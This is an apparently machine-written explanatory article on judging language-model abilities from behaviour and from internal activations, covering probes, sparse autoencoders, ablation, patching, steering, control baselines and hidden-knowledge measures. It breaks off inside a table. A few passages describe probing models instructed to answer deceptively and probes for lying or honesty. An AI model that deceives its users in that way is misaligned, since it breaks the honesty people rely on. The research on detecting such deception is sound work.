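# Assessing the cognitive abilities of language models from internal representations and from behaviour

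## Two kinds of evidence about what a model can do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, and the trained models can answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Nobody programmed in each of these abilities, so researchers have to find out after training which ones a given model has.

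Researchers can look for an ability in a model's behaviour or in its internal computations. Behavioural tests use only what an observer can see without examining the model's internal workings: its answers, its choices, the confidence it states, and the probabilities it gives to different continuations. For internal evidence, researchers record the numbers the model computes between reading the text and producing the output, and look for signs of the ability in them. Anyone can question a commercial chatbot, but recording its internal numbers requires access to the model itself, so most research on internal evidence uses open-weight models, which anyone can download.

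The two kinds of evidence often agree. When they do not, which one to believe depends on how each can go wrong.

### How a model turns text into probabilities

Suppose we want to find out whether a model knows that Paris is the capital of France. The simplest behavioural test is to give it the words "The capital of France is" and see what comes next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream. The text then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block moves information between tokens, for example from "France" to "is", and a second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. Both blocks add their output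 to the residual stream. The state after three layers is therefore a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a long survey of the field:

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

Here h₀ is the starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in each layer. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token, such as h₃ at the token "is".

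After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final token with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A program then picks a token, which researchers call decoding. It may always take the most probable token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities. If the probabilities were, for example, 40% for "a", 35% for "Paris" and 1% for "Lyon", a program that takes the most probable token would write "a", perhaps as the start of "a city of two million people". The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the computation runs again.

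### Five tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. In the example, they would collect statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", record the activation at the last token of each, and fit weights that give true statements a high score and false ones a low score. If the probe also separates true from false statements about countries it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with whether a statement is true.

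Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, used probes alongside a behavioural test of the same ability. They asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, for years from 1525 to 2524. Larger models rated years far from the present as more similar to each other than years near it. The researchers then used probes to try to recover a matching measure of distance from the residual streams of ten open-weight models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen2.5 models, this worked best in the later layers. The internal and behavioural results broadly agree, although the researchers had fixed "the present" at 2025 for every model. Estimates from the ratings alone put it at 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

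Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to approximate each activation as closely as possible with a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for something a person can recognise. One might be active wherever a text mentions France, another wherever it deals with capital cities. After training, a person or another language model looks at the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description of it.

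Probes and SAEs leave the model as it is. To find out what an activation does, researchers have to interfere:

- Ablation removes a part of the model, or sets it to zero, to see what stops working. Researchers could subtract the "France" feature from the residual stream and check whether "Paris" loses probability.
- Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Researchers run "The capital of Italy is", save the activation at "Italy" in some middle layer, and insert it at "France" in the other sentence. If the output moves from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried the information about the country.
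- Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations during a run, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector may be the probe's own weights, or the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements.

An effect from steering shows influence and little more, because one added vector can disturb several features at once, as Barez and colleagues warn.

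Probes and many behavioural tests both produce scores, and the usual yardstick for a score is the AUROC. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a truth probe gives these five results:

| Statement | True? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | 0.9 |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | yes | 0.7 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | 0.6 |
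| Canberra is the capital of Australia | yes | 0.4 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | no | 0.2 |

Three true and two false statements make six pairs. The true statement scores higher in five of them, and in the sixth, Sydney scores higher than Canberra. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a tied pair counts as half. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would classify only three of the five statements correctly. AUROC needs no cut-off and ignores the scale of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing a probe with, for example, the probability the model assigns to each statement.

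### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt it to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, explaining away successes but treating failures as evidence that competence is missing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the same worry about grammar tests, where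 a critic may demand near-perfect scores from a network while excusing people's slips.

Developmental psychologists use the term "auxiliary task demand" for a difficulty that a test adds and that is unrelated to the ability being tested, as when a child does not understand the experimenter's question. Such demands are a common cause of misleading failures. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. Their more demanding grammar test showed a model two sentences, one ending in "that chair" and the other in "that chairs", and told it to answer 1 or 2. The less demanding version compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences, without asking it a question. Comparing probabilities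 generally gave better results, and the gap was larger in smaller models. Word prediction and digit analogies followed the same pattern. On trick questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer, the link between this gap and model size was not statistically significant, and the Pythia models were an exception to the general trend.

The undemanding format may simply be more lenient for the digit analogies, which compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list, because lucky guesses from a list count as correct. Leniency does not explain the difference for grammar, where both formats offer two options and guessing gets half of them right.

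A model can fail a test because of decoding alone. The imaginary model above fails a test that requires "Paris" as the next word, but passes one that checks whether "Paris" is more probable than "Lyon".

A model's score can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In a false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model is asked where Sally will look. A harder version asks what one character believes about another character's false belief. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), base models, which have only learned to continue text, failed this harder version at every size up to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.09 as a base model and 0.94 after training to follow instructions. The base model scored below chance (0.50) because it reported the true state of affairs instead of the belief. However,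 base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach the top score when the prompt contained an explicit scaffold. The scaffold may do part of the task for the model, but the result makes it hard to conclude from the failures without it that the models lack the ability.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, which can repeat its internal processing a chosen number of times before it answers. In one test sentence, someone needed larger jars because some objects were too big, and the model had to name the objects. Given the same question, it preferred "jars" with few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", with more.

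Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute that involves this defence. Language models did well on letter puzzles of the form "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", then did worse when other researchers shuffled the alphabet. The critics concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The defenders answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, and that the models' trouble with counting is a separate weakness. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability, which no score can settle.

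Misleading successes are more familiar. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one item, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the model has to say what "it" refers to. The designers thought this required knowledge of the world. By 2020, models scored above 90%, but more than a tenth of the original items could be solved by simple word association, such as between "racecar" and "fast". When another group then deleted the candidate nouns, or the whole first half of the sentence, models still scored above chance, even though the remaining text gave them no way to work out the answer.

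A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested if it has memorised the answers. According to Barez and colleagues, even one copy of a test in the training text can inflate a model's score on it. Ivanova therefore advises against using famous test items, even with small changes, and recommends many tests that differ in content and format. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports, for example, that accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B when researchers varied how characters enter, leave and talk in false-belief stories and searched for the hardest cases. In the running example, a model might write "Paris" after any sentence that mentions France, and asking for France's largest port would reveal this.

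### How activations mislead

Evidence from activations has versions of both problems. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. The residual stream is a running sum, so results of earlier steps can stay in it after they stop mattering, and a probe will find them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judge statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they listed the features most closely aligned with the probe and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only two of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers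 removed. Ablating equally sized sets that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, the difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but their importance to the probe was a poor guide to how much they affected the answers.

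*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a starker split between the features a probe uses and those that affect the model's output. Across four concepts in Llama-3.2-1B, ablating features that mattered only to the probe never changed the model's top prediction, while ablating those that mattered only to the output always did. One of the four probes, for truthfulness, was barely better than chance, so it adds little evidence. An unchanged prediction also doesn't prove that the ablated information is unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Control tasks and other checks on probes address other doubts like these.

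The other danger is mislabelling a feature. Someone might name an SAE feature "logical deduction" because it is active in passages full of proofs, when it may only be responding to the word "therefore". Tiwari and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2026), who found that features selected for their link to reasoning often track such words rather than the reasoning itself.

A label can also be too narrow. Sahin and colleagues patched single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used pairs of false-belief stories that differed in whether the character's belief still matched the world. A group of heads in layers 29 to 35 carried that difference. Calling them "theory-of-mind heads" would be too narrow, because the same analysis found largely the same heads for stories about outdated photographs and for short Python programs in which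 a copied list keeps its old values. Across heads, the effects for belief and for code correlated at about 0.9. Steering with a vector from the photograph stories moved the belief answers slightly more than steering with a vector from the belief stories did. Transfer was weaker in other directions, down to 23% of the full effect from code to photographs, so some processing may still be specific to each subject. On this evidence, it is more accurate to say that these heads detect a mismatch between a record and the current state of things.

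### Does the mechanism matter?

Abilities can reasonably be defined by behaviour alone. People judge what other people and animals can do by their behaviour, and did so long before anyone could record from a neuron. On this view, a model that solves new logic problems of every kind can reason, whatever happens in its layers, and a pattern in the activations that never affects any output is not an ability. Requiring a particular mechanism also risks what Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one cannot be real competence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) similarly argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that dismissing models as "just next-token predictors" needs further justification.

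Those who think that mechanism matters point out that every test is finite, so two models can give identical answers even if one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Millière and Rathkopf describe a giant table of memorised sums that gives the right answer to every sum it contains. They argue that it is not competent at addition because it cannot handle a new sum. They also think that looking inside a model is the quickest way to learn whether some auxiliary factor caused a failure. For them, the relevant mechanism is the algorithm, whatever hardware runs it, because otherwise computers would by definition be unable to have any human ability.

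The lookup table supports the behavioural view more than it first seems to. Its flaw is that it would fail on sums it doesn't contain, which is a fact about behaviour that a long enough test would reveal. If competence is the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, activations are useful mainly as evidence about conditions nobody has tested, and someone who defines abilities by behaviour can accept them as such evidence. The two views clearly disagree only about a table large enough to hold every sum anyone could ask. A strict behaviourist would have to say that this table can add. Nobody has such a table, and disputes about actual models are mostly about which evidence better predicts how the model will do on the next problem.

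## How a finding read from activations is checked

A probe that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.95 may have found something the model computes about truth. It may also have memorised which words go with which label, or picked up a pattern that an untrained network would also contain. The model may not use the information the probe finds, and the probe may fail on reworded statements. Researchers have a check for each of these problems, and passing one doesn't guarantee that a finding will pass the others.

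### Random labels

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so part of its accuracy may come from its own training and not from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "run" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict such tags. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

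selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes learn to tell nouns from verbs, with these invented results:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Small neural network | 94% | 88% | 6 points |

The neural network probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so it could be getting most of its score by memorising words. The linear probe's 90% is better evidence of what the activations contain.

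In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed the part-of-speech accuracy. Ranking a model's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were more selective, at 31.4.

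*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the same probes were applied to an untrained model. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify a word from its activations, so low selectivity does not prove that the activations lack the property being tested.

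The random labels also have to fit the suspected shortcut. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new examples, and the control mainly catches errors in the analysis. Hewitt and Liang's version detects memorisation because the same words appear again in the test data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was position. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could score well by recognising where an activation came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. Probes trained on the real labels still had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Other baselines replace the activations instead of the labels. *Examining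 Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the bare text, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses another model's activations.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it falsely identified brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test for language models, which is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights and see whether it still finds something.

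One of its experiments used BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden words. Probes had to tell positive from negative film reviews, using activations from the trained model and from 100 copies with random weights. If k of the B random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 100 random copies, the p-value cannot go below 1/101, or about 0.01. The probes on trained BERT clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have found a significant difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

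A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The input vectors alone gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly. Because the random copies of the model kept the trained input vectors, the experiment could separate the layers' contribution from that of the input vectors, which already contained most of the geographic information.

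Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activate the feature. Researchers normally take high scores on this test as a sign that an SAE has found meaningful features.

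In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was narrow at 6.9 billion parameters and wider in the smallest models. Scores dropped to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A good score therefore requires little more than a consistent vector for each token. A feature can score well because "active on the word 'the'" describes it accurately, even if the feature does nothing interesting.

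In the later layers of the trained models, features were active on a wider range of tokens, while features in the random networks responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Their own result undermines the usual score, but it doesn't show that features from trained models are artefacts.

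### Removing the information

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a decodable property by deleting it from the activations and measuring what happens to behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property of the text, removed the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. For a direction w of length 1, each removal is

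h′ = h − (w · h)w

They then let BERT predict words from the reduced activations. Removing anything may do damage, so they compared each result with the removal of equally many random directions. Word prediction started at about 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
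| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech clearly matters to the model's performance. The starts of phrases were easy to decode, but deleting that information did not harm performance. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage, so that result is weak evidence either way. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removing the property.

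In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting the directions that encode phrase starts then lowered it by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random directions. Whether a model "uses" a property can depend on the task.

The result also depends on how the information is removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the original procedure, so those cases gave no evidence that the model used the property. Two newer methods that remove information more precisely did more damage than random removal.

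Removing part of a model's activations can refute a plausible explanation of its behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a model with 160 million parameters at a stage of training when it chose the wrong name in a sentence more often than chance. One direction in its activations encoded whether a name had already appeared, so it seemed a likely cause of the errors. If it were, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the researchers subtracted four times as much.

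A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret if the model holds a second copy of the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still carries the input. The same is true of B, so someone who ablates one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that A affects it.

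### Patching and steering

That last step is a simple activation patch, which sets A to the value it has when the input is 1. If the output changes as expected, the patched activation can influence the output, but this does not show that the model normally uses this route.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network of three hidden units. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is

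y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network therefore returns x, and the signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0 in a normal run. If we run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as a run on 5 without changing h₃, because it uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

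They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, so the correct ending is "Mary". An automated search found a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction shrank to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, with reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

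Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The MLP patches flipped at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They also show that Makelov and colleagues' test wrongly rejects h₃, the right answer in the three-unit network. Patching h₃ gives 5, but the result drops to 1.8 when the part of that direction that cannot affect the output is removed. Makelov and colleagues had already answered the first point by noting that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping an answer alone. The second point is a problem for their test, but it does not explain why patching the whole MLP had no such effect. That comparison seems the better evidence that GPT-2 does not normally send the signal this way.

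Researchers don't yet know how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range the model produces on its own. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways in the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds test cases in which the harmful interventions are known, so researchers can measure how well a detector finds them.

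Researchers also use patching to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might first determine the order of the names and then pick one. They train a function, called the alignment map, to find the part of the activation that holds the name order. They then swap that part between sentences and count how often the output changes the way it would if the model followed the algorithm.

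Most studies allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. In the paper's experiments, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

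The result came from the map rather than the model, as happens with an overpowered probe. Sutter and colleagues note that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and guarantees nothing about new inputs, although in their experiments they scored the maps on held-out data. In defence of linear maps, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody has yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also find false pathways, including one in which the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

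Steering experiments need a random baseline because any large change to the activations can alter the output. In an experiment with an OLMo model, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that steering with a random direction lowered the rate of "social" outputs by about 8 points at the highest strength. The direction taken from a probe raised the rate by 34 points relative to that baseline, and lowered it by 25 when reversed, so its effect was not just that of a large change to the activations.

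A steering vector may outperform random vectors without controlling what its label describes. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested vectors taken from multiple-choice answers. Compared with random vectors of equal length, their standardised effect was 4.94 when the answer letters kept their original meanings and zero when the letters were reversed. A vector that controlled only the meaning of the answer would have worked both times. A clear separation between positive and negative examples in the activations does not predict successful steering either. Across 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between the two sets of examples explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked.

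### New wordings, datasets and models

Small changes in wording can make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty" direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models, which came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families and had 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Replacing a few words lowered the AUROC as much as translating the question into another language and back, which suggests that the probe had not learned about honesty in general.

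Probes that work on simple statements can fail on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, as one would expect if they detected that "Paris" and "France" belong together, whatever the sentence said about them. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Both groups had done equally well on the simple statements, so only the test on negated statements showed the difference between them.

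Probes trained on one kind of truth work on some other kinds but not all. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, and each scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for five types of true and false statement worked on one another's data, but a probe trained on one form of lying scored about 0.28 on that data, well below chance. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. Poor transfer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general representation of truth, because a probe trained on narrow data may find a different direction.

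*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from similar failures. It calls most pairs of truth directions nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarity was below 0.5. That threshold is high, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.03. A value of 0.4, for example, would indicate considerable overlap.

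A probe's weights do not carry over to another model, because each model has its own activation space. Researchers have to repeat the whole procedure for each new model, and the result may differ. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could decode which category a concept belongs to in all four models it tested. Changing the decoded direction influenced word predictions fairly strongly in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

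### From decodable to used for an ability

These checks support four claims of increasing strength:

1. **The property is decodable.** A probe predicts it from the activations of new examples better than chance.
2. **The signal is specific.** The probe beats random labels and untrained networks, and it still works when the wording or subject changes.
3. **The model uses it.** Removing or changing the information affects the output more than an equally large random change does, by a route that is active in normal runs.
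4. **The model uses it for the named ability.** The intervention affects varied tests of that ability and leaves unrelated tasks largely alone.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that the first claim can hold without the third in small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, a distance, and which open bracket had to close next. Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the bracket due to close next ruined performance. For the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues patched in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the evidence supports the third claim but not the fourth if the heads are labelled "theory of mind", because their role is not limited to beliefs.

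A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the same positions, but patching them had no effect.

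## Facts a model can recognise but does not say

A model that names Istanbul as the capital of Turkey may contain no information about the correct capital, or it may contain the information and fail to produce it, as people do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. A test that counts right answers marks the answer wrong in both cases.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its response was right. The signal was strongest at the tokens that spell out the answer within a longer response, and at the tokens just before and after it. In some cases the activations favoured the right answer even though the model had written a wrong one.

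An error signal alone doesn't show that a model encodes the fact. Activations could indicate that "Istanbul" is an unreliable guess without containing anything about Ankara. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter test, in which the right answer must score higher than wrong answers to the same question.

### Knowledge as ranking

Take one question, the correct answers to it in their various wordings, and a list of plausible wrong answers. A scoring function S is any procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge, K, as the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

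K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

Suppose a model gets the question about Turkey, and we score five answers by their output probability and with a probe. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Istanbul | no | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ankara | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Izmir | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
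| The city of Ankara | yes | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Bursa | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. Output probability ranks "Ankara" above Izmir and Bursa but below Istanbul, and it ranks "The city of Ankara" above only Bursa. The correct answer ranks higher in three of the six pairs, so K is 0.5. The probe ranks "Ankara" above all three wrong answers and "The city of Ankara" above all but Istanbul, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. If the probe had also ranked "The city of Ankara" above Istanbul, K would be 1, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as full knowledge of the fact.

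K resembles the AUROC but is calculated separately for each question. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy for the model would give every answer to that question the same score. Its AUROC over many questions could be well above 0.5, because answers to easy questions are more often right. Its K would be 0, because it never scores one answer to a question above another.

Scores fall into two groups. An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score satisfies

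mean K (internal) > highest mean K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin that excludes chance differences. In the example, the probe exceeds output probability by 0.33, a relative gap of 67%. If output probability were the only possible external score and the same thing happened over many questions, the model would have hidden knowledge.

### The Inside-Out experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions each. The questions came from facts in the Wikidata database and covered four relations: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Questions about these relations have a single clear answer that is hard to guess, unlike questions about capital cities, which have only about 200 possible answers.

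For each question, the model gave one answer with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 1,000 more by random sampling. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged which were correct. In 64% of questions, the exact answer from the database was not among those generated, so the researchers added it to the list. They checked 1,080 of the judge's verdicts by hand and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate. That figure slightly overstates the judge's reliability, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. Of the answers the judge marked correct, between 91% and 100% were correct, depending on the relation.

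They used three external scores. The simplest is the probability that the model would write the answer a after the question q, which is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Longer answers tend to score lower because their probability is a product of more factors. The length-normalised version corrects for this by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 has P(a|q) = 0.009 and a normalised score of about 0.095.

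For the third score, P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer and ask it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. They then read off the logits of the two letters:

P(True) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

P(a|q) measures how likely the model is to produce an answer, and P(True) measures how likely it is to judge a given answer correct. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked poorly in early trials and was dropped.

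The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for a question followed by an answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and removed overlaps with the test facts. They used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. If they had collected the model's right and wrong answers from all questions, most of the wrong ones would have come from questions it couldn't answer, and the probe might have learned to recognise those questions.

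The probe had a higher mean K than every external score for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap between the probe and the best external score was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score throughout, so the models marked right answers as true more reliably than they produced them.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

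| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
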